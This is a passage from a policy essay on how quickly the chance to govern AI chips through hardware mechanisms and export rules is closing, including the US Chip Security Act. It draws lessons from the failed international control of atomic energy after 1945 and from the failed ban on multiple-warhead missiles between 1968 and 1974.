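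Licences and off-switches are closer to Clipper, because an outside authority would hold keys that control other people's machines. Thousands of separate checks would be much harder to fool than a 16-bit checksum, but they would not protect customers from an authority that misused its keys. A flawed location check might miss some smuggled chips, but a flawed off-switch could shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

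## How fast the chance to govern chips is closing

If engineers cannot add a mechanism to existing chips, it covers only chips sold after a government requires it. The harm from starting late then depends on how soon the new chips matter more than the old ones, and on how much the old ones can still do.

### Old chips as a share of the total

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI measured growth of roughly six times in 2023, and it finds some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant. These figures describe sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the world's total stock of AI computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, so 2.5 times a year is a slightly cautious figure for its growth.

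Suppose that from a certain day every new chip carries a governance mechanism, and that total computing power grows by a factor of g each year. After n years, the chips sold before that day supply at most 1/gⁿ of the total.

| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |

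The true shares would be lower, because some old chips break or go out of use. Estimates of how long that takes differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* assumes several years but does not subtract retired chips, because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years. Epoch AI has also measured the time from a chip design's release to the last known model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its time. The median was 3.9 years for the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that were no longer used for such models. A design no longer used for the largest models can still train smaller ones, so its chips matter for at least that long.

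Measured by share of total computing power, then, governments get a new chance to govern chips with each generation. A government that missed the H100 could put its mechanism into a successor, and within about three years the old chips would be a small part of the total. Turnover can be quick. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that Nvidia's Blackwell generation had largely displaced the H100 and H200 during 2025, with one Blackwell model, the B300, accounting for most of the computing power Nvidia was then selling. Still, if a rule due at the end of 2027 slips by a year, old chips will supply 16 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2030 instead of 6 percent.

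### What the old chips can still do

The opposing calculation counts what the old chips can do. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the low estimate used earlier, then three years from now one H100 will be able to do what takes 27 today. That number is rough, because some of the savings may depend on features that only newer chips have, but the rate could also be far higher than threefold. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers had moved chips equal to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. After three years of such progress, those chips could do work that would now take about 18 million H100s, more than the whole world's stock at the start of 2026, which Epoch put at a little over 15 million.

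Wear and tear is unlikely to offset this. On this measure, an old stock becomes less capable only if more than two-thirds of its working chips go out of service each year. A cloud company might replace chips that fast at the low end of Princeton's range, because newer ones are cheaper to run, but a smuggler who cannot easily buy newer chips has a strong reason to keep using old ones.

Old chips also become more useful for running models. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so it overstates how much more useful an old chip becomes, and it doesn't directly measure gains in training. But the trend matters to anyone who has obtained a dangerous model and wants to run many copies.

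A project's share of the world's computing power is the better measure if governments fear that a secret project might overtake the ones they can see. Better algorithms help both sides about equally, so a group with 6 percent of the computing power does not catch up as a result. The AI Futures Project was thinking about share when it estimated how many chips the United States and China could locate. Absolute numbers are the better measure if the goal is to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, which is the kind of goal Scher and colleagues have. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when other people have better models.

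Neither worldwide figure is quite right for export controls. Old chips become a small share of the total only where new chips with the mechanism are added. If the United States stops selling advanced chips to China, the smuggled ones there will be used alongside Chinese chips, which lack the American mechanism. The share of China's computing power that an American rule can reach may then hardly rise, even if it rises quickly elsewhere.

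### Six to eight years for the hardest mechanisms

A government can only require what engineers know how to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most demanding mechanisms, such as compute meters and guard processors, are six to eight years or more from widespread use. Its only source for this estimate is Aarne and colleagues, who allow 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop such a mechanism and another four years for enough chips to include it. The estimate can't be checked against a finished project, because nobody has yet manufactured the guard processor or the embedded off-switch, or attacked a working example in a laboratory.

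Four years for deployment looks long compared with the figures in the table above. If every new chip had the mechanism and the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of that computing power would have it after two years. Four years would be about right if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year.

Governments may no longer be able to impose a mechanism by the time it is ready. They can do so now because a few firms, all in the United States or allied places, make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari describes two scenarios, one in which this leverage has eroded by about 2032 and one in which it lasts until about 2036. These dates are judgements, and each could be wrong by years, but they can be used to calculate when development would have to start if governments want 90 percent of the world's AI computing power to carry the mechanism by the time their leverage ends.

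| Leverage ends | Yearly growth | Chips must start shipping by | Latest start, if development takes 1.5 years | Latest start, if it takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2.5 times | Mid-2029 | Start of 2028 | Mid-2025 |
| 2032 | 1.5 times | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2022 |
| 2036 | 2.5 times | Mid-2033 | Start of 2032 | Mid-2029 |
| 2036 | 1.5 times | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2026 |

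The estimated deadline ranges from 2022 to 2032 depending on the assumptions, so the range can support both the view that it is already too late and the view that there are five years to spare. A slowdown in chip sales would bring the deadline forward by about three years because, although it would slow the spread of AI, it would also slow the replacement of old chips.

With this much uncertainty, the case for requiring these mechanisms now is weak, but the case for starting to develop them is strong because development commits nobody to install anything. Ansari advises governments to fund the research and not to "legislate the outcome prematurely", since a regulator loses credibility when nobody can comply with its rule. In the meantime, governments could agree on common standards for chip registries, identity checks on people who rent computing power, and hardware security. A registry would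 help with almost any later rule and would require no new technology.

### What would end the leverage

The most obvious threat is that chip making spreads. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, dominated. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres. Chip design is already less concentrated than chip making. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google designs, equivalent to 2 million H100s by Epoch's count, so a mechanism that only Nvidia adopted would miss a large part of the market. But a government that can regulate the factories can, at least in principle, impose rules on every firm that orders from them.

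China is trying hardest to build an industry outside this system, but experts disagree about how close it is. Ansari collects several assessments. According to one, Chinese manufacturing is "generations behind" in key equipment. According to another, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and according to a third, self-sufficiency is years or even decades away. These assessments partly address different questions, because a country can design a good chip long before it can make millions of them.

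Epoch's data suggest that China's problem is still the quantity of chips. Since 2022 about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China, including chips made there, against 72 percent to the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That gap is encouraging for export controls, but less so for a mechanism meant to hold everyone below a fixed level of danger, because a Chinese chip doesn't have to match Nvidia's to escape an American rule. A state can make up for slower chips by using more of them and more electricity.

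Governments can try to prolong their leverage. The MATCH Act, which Congress is considering along with the Chip Security Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened its servicing rules, so companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. The bill would cost allies revenue, since ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. It may also give China more reason to build the machines itself.

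Training spread over many sites threatens chip governance in a different way. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic between sites hard to recognise. A developer could also divide the work among cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. According to a RAND analysis, training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations and could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. It is unclear whether such methods can match the largest centralised runs. If they can, Ansari thinks physically detecting frontier training might become impossible within a decade. The sceptic Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", which no one could govern without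 controlling all of it.

Distributed training mostly weakens rules that depend on finding large clusters. A meter or location check inside each chip works the same way whether the chip is in a cluster of 100,000 or on its own. If distributed training succeeds, these built-in mechanisms will matter more, and each chip sold without one will be a bigger missed opportunity to govern.

### The Chip Security Act

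Location checks are much closer to use than meters or guard processors, so their delay has been mainly political. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, ten months after its introduction. By then its deadlines had grown longer. Rehman, a concerned outsider with no legal training, assumes industry pressure was the reason but offers no direct evidence.

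The bill passed committee unanimously but was still not law on December 4. In July congressional negotiators moved to attach it, with two other export-control bills, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed and that they expected to release the full package within days.

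If the rule takes effect at the end of 2027, the world's AI computing power will by then be more than ten times what it was when the bill first appeared, assuming it keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. The total would equal about 94 million H100s, with about 26 million of them outside the United States if national shares stay the same.

Some of those 26 million chips could still be governed. The committee's text also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an old chip that lawfully changes hands would come under the rule. Other owners may agree to a retrofit. The chips that smugglers obtained in the meantime, which are the bill's main concern, would remain ungoverned.

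### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Because the account is second-hand and Foster supports the bill, it is weak evidence on its own.

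Nvidia's conduct is better evidence of whether chip tracking is feasible. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, three months before the association's objection, and confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia would not discuss whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, it decided to make foreign neoclouds use the service, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed tracking could not work.

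It is fair to call the tracking system "untested", but that is a poor reason to reject the bill. Chip owners have little reason to deploy the system at scale until someone makes them. If lawmakers wait for it to work at scale before requiring it, it will stay untested indefinitely. The industry could fairly reply that a government should not experiment on every exported chip at once. The testing period that CSET's researchers recommend would address that concern.

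The bill's text further weakens the claim that the rule is infeasible. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chip, statements from the companies, and on-site audits, which inspectors can already carry out. The text also asks for verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so it cannot require anything infeasible.

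However, this flexibility would let the department satisfy the bill with the weakest option on the list. Rehman points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the dates could move smuggled or missing chips around before the inspectors came, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. A company could also argue that the reference to the day of enactment excludes any better technique developed later. If so, Congress would have fixed the rule at the level of 2026, and the bill's supporters, who have already waited 19 months for a rule, might then have to wait for an amendment.

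### What would show how much time is left

Some of the disagreement would shrink if governments or research groups took a few measurements every year.

- **Growth of the installed base, by country.** Epoch already estimates this from sales and customs records. A fall from 2.5 towards 1.5 times a year would mean that mechanisms have to be ready about three years sooner.
- **What old chips can do.** A laboratory could keep a fixed cluster of H100s and record each year how capable a model it can train in, say, three months. This would show how much algorithmic progress carries over to old hardware, which is what the absolute-numbers argument depends on.
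- **A working prototype.** A government could pay one team to build a guard processor or a meter and another to break it. Even a failure would tell it more about development times than the single estimate now in use.
- **China's output.** The figure to watch is how many AI chips its factories make without foreign equipment, since the performance of its best design shows little about volume.
- **The largest distributed training run, compared with the largest centralised one.** If the gap narrows for several years running, rules based on finding clusters have little time left.

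The most useful numbers for location checks are the proportion of exported chips that still respond a year after sale and how many of the unresponsive ones turn out to be missing on inspection. Nvidia could begin to supply the first number now from the roughly 100,000 chips already on its service, although customers who volunteered for monitoring are probably the least likely to be smugglers.

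## International control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

People who want an early agreement on AI often cite the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries accepted controls. The talks failed, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" The comparison supports early action only if governments had a real chance of agreement and lost it by waiting.

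### An international owner for the dangerous plants

Some scientists wanted negotiations to start before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks, but neither took the advice. After Hiroshima, governments moved quickly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study printed for the US House of Representatives, reports that the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission in November 1945, the Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote.

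Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. It relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the board's drafting. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March 1946.

The consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work. Most of the steps that produce fuel for a reactor also produce material for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owner intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine and every plant that made material for bombs. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. Countries could still run safer activities, such as power reactors, under the Authority's licence.

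The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have plants too. The consultants thought a government that did this would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year to go to war and stop it. In the terms used earlier, the seizure was the trigger, and the design was meant to make the warning longer than the lead time of the response.

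The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope that would make it useless for bombs, but this part of the design was weak from the start. Other scientists questioned it so quickly that by April 9, 1946, the government had already called experts together to assess how much safety denaturing offered, according to a State Department press release of that date, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Denaturing never worked as the consultants had hoped.

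### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN commission. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. His main addition was punishment for violators. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*. In his speech of June 14, 1946, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it.

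Baruch believed the warning of illegal bomb-building might be as short as three months, which left no time for debate. But Acheson and other critics thought the Security Council veto hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power did this, the others could go to war without the Council's permission, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not change that.

The veto clause did cause diplomatic problems. The United States had insisted on a veto in the UN Charter because it would not let other countries order its troops into action. The Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted, depended on the veto for protection. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received Baruch's speech warmly but criticised the clause in private as "unrealistic". Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department and thought the clause gave the Soviet side an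 easy reason to reject the plan without discussing how control would work.

### Who gives up what first

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. A committee would work out how to check compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

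| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | Countries ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once controls are working, with no date set | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | Begins in the early stages | Countries settle the details later |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | The United States has no bombs, and inspectors may never have entered the Soviet Union |

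Each side's plan required the other to take the greater risk first. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead. Truman thought the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. American forces were also shrinking fast while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so the bomb was becoming more important to American defence as the talks went on.

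The order of steps in Baruch's plan predated him, although critics often blame his changes for the failure of the talks. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan's survey of Soviet resources as a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could withdraw after seeing the results. Wu shows that the Acheson-Lilienthal report also began with raw materials and left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee had insisted on a transition in stages, and the consultants added it unwillingly. Without Baruch's punishment clause, the talks would have gone more smoothly, but the two sides would still have disagreed about who should disarm or open up first.

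The two sides could not easily solve this by trading small concessions, because neither could take back what it revealed. Inspections would show the United States where to bomb Soviet plants, and the United States could not take back instructions for making a bomb after sharing them. Destroyed bombs would be easier to replace than secrets, provided the United States kept the material inside them. In 1947 the commission could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The American delegate wanted to settle who would control the nuclear fuel afterwards, and the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction.

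### Three years of talks

On December 31, 1946, the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission.

The commission then worked out detailed rules for inspectors, including how they could search for hidden plants. Soviet delegates accepted periodic inspections of plants that a country had declared but offered almost nothing on hidden ones. They also suggested that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". American negotiators did not explore which cases these were, which Wu considers a possible missed opportunity.

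In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a Soviet draft directive from November 1948 that still treated limits on production as useless without a ban on weapons. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks that November.

### Did anyone lose a chance?

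The physical conditions for control were unusually good in 1946. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year. Only a few mines, such as Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, were known to have uranium ore rich enough for weapons. The UN commission's scientific committee found no technical reason to think control impossible, although its Soviet member called the findings conditional because the Americans had supplied most of the information. By late 1949, inspectors would also have had to account for whatever bomb material the Soviet Union had made.

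Political support was broad but less solid. The General Assembly's vote committed nobody to a particular plan. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90 percent thought other countries would soon make one. A month later, only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council.

The evidence from Moscow is more discouraging. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, examines papers of Stalin's that became available long after Wu wrote. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose all verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies.

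Holloway thinks Stalin mainly meant this apparent concession as a reasonable-sounding alternative that would deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko, one of the negotiators, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection is not conclusive, but it fits the dates of the bomb programme.

Stalin also had grounds to fear inspection. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given American planners the target list they lacked.

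American leaders were not eager for a deal either. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. The United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after the talks opened. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by the middle of that year the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. They think that better policymaking would not have changed the result, and that it would have taken something much larger, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

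This argument is persuasive for the period after August 1945, but it is harder to judge what would have happened if the United States had approached the Soviet Union earlier or more directly. In September 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson suggested that the Soviet Union refrain from building a bomb while the West shared peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use its own bombs. The United States consulted Britain and Canada first, which may have looked to the Soviets like a conspiracy. There is little reason to think Stimson's idea would have succeeded, since it had no safeguards and Soviet spies were already inside the American project, but nobody tried it.

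If an attempt to negotiate international control in 1944 or 1945 had a 2 percent chance of success, and one in 1949 had none, then waiting lost only that 2 percent. Given the arms race that followed, even that chance might have justified the attempt. But saying that delay lost a small chance of agreement is a much weaker claim than saying that the world missed an available agreement.

### How the monopoly affected the timing

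The United States could propose a world without atomic bombs only because it alone had them, but that monopoly also made the offer unacceptable to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would have been safer from a surprise attack, but it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs for an unknown number of years and their experience of building them permanently. As the Soviet programme advanced, the Soviet Union had less reason to accept these terms. There may never have been a time when the United States could make the offer and Stalin would have accepted it.

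American officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 25 years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said 20. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was almost exactly right. Groves based his confidence partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so people who didn't know about it could not properly challenge him. Groves had more information than any other official but gave one of the worst forecasts, and the government took it as a reason not to hurry.

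A more accurate forecast might not have led to a better offer, though, because a visible deadline can push a government towards force as well as towards agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for a preventive attack, another option that would expire when the Soviet Union got the bomb.

Early openness had disadvantages too. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation, and the report helped Soviet scientists. Negotiations could also have revealed how few bombs the United States had. These disadvantages would have been small compared with the benefits of a working agreement, but they would have mattered if the talks failed.

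More Soviet records from 1945 could narrow the dispute, especially any that show whether Stalin considered terms for stopping the programme. But they would not show what governments should do about AI. Private companies lead AI development, no country has a monopoly, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. They also warn against drawing too much from the outcome of a single case.

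### What was still possible afterwards

Some forms of control remained possible after 1949. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. This led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker version of the body the consultants had wanted. It inspects nuclear activities but does not own the world's mines and plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the system of promises and inspections. Governments accepted that some countries already had the bomb and used these measures to try to limit how many more would get it. The measures were imperfect. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan received nuclear help for peaceful purposes and went on to build weapons.

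A successful agreement in 1946 would have needed major revision within about a decade. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than the consultants had believed, so owning the known mines would no longer have given the Authority control of the supply. But some kinds of verification became easier, as satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling eventually let countries monitor one another's nuclear activities from a distance. This partly avoided the Soviet objection to foreign inspectors. By waiting, governments lost any chance of a world without nuclear-armed states, though they could later check more modest agreements using methods nobody had in 1946.

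## The failure to ban multiple-warhead missiles, 1968 to 1974

Some nuclear agreements became easier to verify over time, but a ban on multiple-warhead missiles became much harder. In August 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), nuclear warheads that travel on one missile and then separate, each towards its own target. Until a country finished testing MIRVs, others could verify a ban from a distance. After that, they could count the warheads on a missile only by inspecting it, and the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. The United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970 without making an offer that Moscow was likely to accept. American officials knew about this deadline beforehand, so the case is a clearer example of an expiring option than the atomic talks of 1946.

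Supporters of a ban feared that MIRVs would reward whichever side struck first. An attacker needs more than one warhead to be reasonably sure of destroying a missile in a hardened silo. If it needs two, and every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys. If every missile carries eight, a single missile can destroy four others and the 32 warheads on them. In a crisis, each government would then have a reason to fire before it lost its own missiles.

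### Why verification had a deadline

Long-range flight tests are hard to hide. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) cites Ted Greenwood's analysis of how the United States could watch Soviet tests with radars, satellites, and ships and aircraft near the point of impact. These could detect several warheads coming down from one missile. A test ban would also prevent deployment, because military commanders are reluctant to rely on a complicated weapon that has not been flight-tested.

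Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee that a country could replace a missile's one large warhead with several small ones without changing the missile's outward shape. To detect the change, inspectors would have to open the nose of the missile or use something like an X-ray machine at close range, and arrive before anyone could switch the warheads. Scoville thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse such inspections and doubted that the United States could accept them.

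In a declassified paper held by the National Security Archive, American officials concluded that verification would have to rely on a ban on flight tests. They wanted the ban to cover all multiple warheads, including an older type whose warheads scattered around a single target. Otherwise, a country could test a MIRV with its warheads close together and pass it off as the older type. MIRI's draft AI treaty also targets the stage that is easier to detect, which for AI is training.

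### Two years of testing

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reconstructs the American decisions from declassified records. President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which many warheads could overwhelm. Two years later, State Department officials proposed a ban on testing any new strategic weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, insisted that verifying the ban would require on-site inspections, although the evidence suggested that satellites would be enough. The Chiefs approved a position for the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) only after the first MIRV test, on August 16, 1968. Within days the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson's talks never began.

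Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, did not open arms talks until November, partly because he wanted Soviet help with the Vietnam War in return. Testing continued in the meantime. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned Nixon that this "would tie your hand on strategic arms questions". But a moratorium would have kept more choices open than it closed, because the United States could have resumed testing if the talks failed but could not undo a completed test programme. By June it had flown seven land-based missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more tests over the following year, so three-quarters of the programme remained.

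Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Nixon's choice as chief negotiator, proposed that both countries "Stop Where We Are" by freezing the number of missile launchers and banning MIRVs and ABM systems. The two bans supported each other, because the United States would have less need for MIRVs if there were no Soviet defences to overwhelm. Time's *SALT A Season for Reason* reported that Smith wanted a test ban to be the first item of business with Moscow, while the Pentagon wanted to press ahead.

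Smith's agency also supported the proposal with a forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heavy SS-9 missiles. Four hundred such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, or about three for each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles. Two members of Kissinger's staff came to support the proposal. In June 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but by September he had changed his mind. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium "implies trust" in an unpredictable adversary and lacks the protections of a treaty.

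Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviets. At the exploratory talks in Helsinki that November, he did not even let the delegation ask for the Soviets' views on MIRVs. The Soviet delegates did not raise the subject either.

### An offer designed for refusal

In the spring of 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for an immediate halt to deploying offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind Nixon, but it made it harder for him to ignore MIRVs. In April his negotiators offered a ban, and the Soviet side proposed its own in response.

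| | American offer | Soviet counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on testing | Yes | No |
| Ban on production | No | Yes |
| Ban on deployment | Yes | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Yes | No |
| Main advantage to the side proposing it | Could stockpile a weapon it had already tested | Could finish its own tests and catch up |

Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, explained the flaw in the American offer to GBH in *Interview with Raymond Garthoff* (1986). Under the offer, the United States could have built thousands of MIRVs and kept them in storage, while the Soviet Union could not have run the tests it needed to develop even one. The delegation asked to add a ban on production while keeping the demand for inspections, but the White House refused.

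The inspections were not essential. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that American intelligence could safely monitor a ban without them. According to Garthoff, the United States did not yet know how it would carry out the inspections. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the American terms also included inspecting Soviet air-defence missiles and dismantling early-warning radars.

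Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspections to make sure that Moscow would refuse. Kissinger's memoirs, which Krepon quotes, support this reading. Kissinger wrote that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". The Soviet counter-offer was no better a basis for a ban, since it would have let testing finish, after which nobody could have checked deployment. But Moscow was replying to terms that the White House did not expect it to accept, so the counter-offer is weak evidence of how it would have answered a better offer.

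McCloy protested to Nixon in June that the American position almost guaranteed a new round of arms competition. He also doubted that a MIRV ban "would be negotiable at a later date" if the two sides dropped it from the package.

### The agreement of 1972 and the Soviet response

The United States deployed MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025). In May 1972 Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreements. A treaty limited each country to two ABM sites, which removed much of the original justification for MIRVs. A five-year agreement capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

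| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Warheads, as the White House claimed in June 1972 | 5,900 | 3,700 |

The warhead figures come from a letter in which Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended the agreement to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. As an answer to the complaint that Nixon had let the Soviet Union have more missiles, the figures worked only while the Soviet Union had no MIRVs. Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

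Soviet engineers began flight tests in late 1972 or in 1973, depending on the account, and deployment started in 1974. The Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate, it would have closed the gap cited in Haig's letter in four to five years if the United States had added no warheads.

Kissinger now wanted limits, and in May 1973 he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had deployed. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two countries tentatively agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Potter cites an estimate which suggests that the Soviet Union could not have reached this ceiling before about 1981, even with a crash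 programme.

The danger predicted in 1969 came from a different missile. The SS-9 never carried MIRVs, but its successor, the SS-18, entered deployment with eight warheads in 1975, three years earlier than the agency had predicted.

### Kissinger's regret

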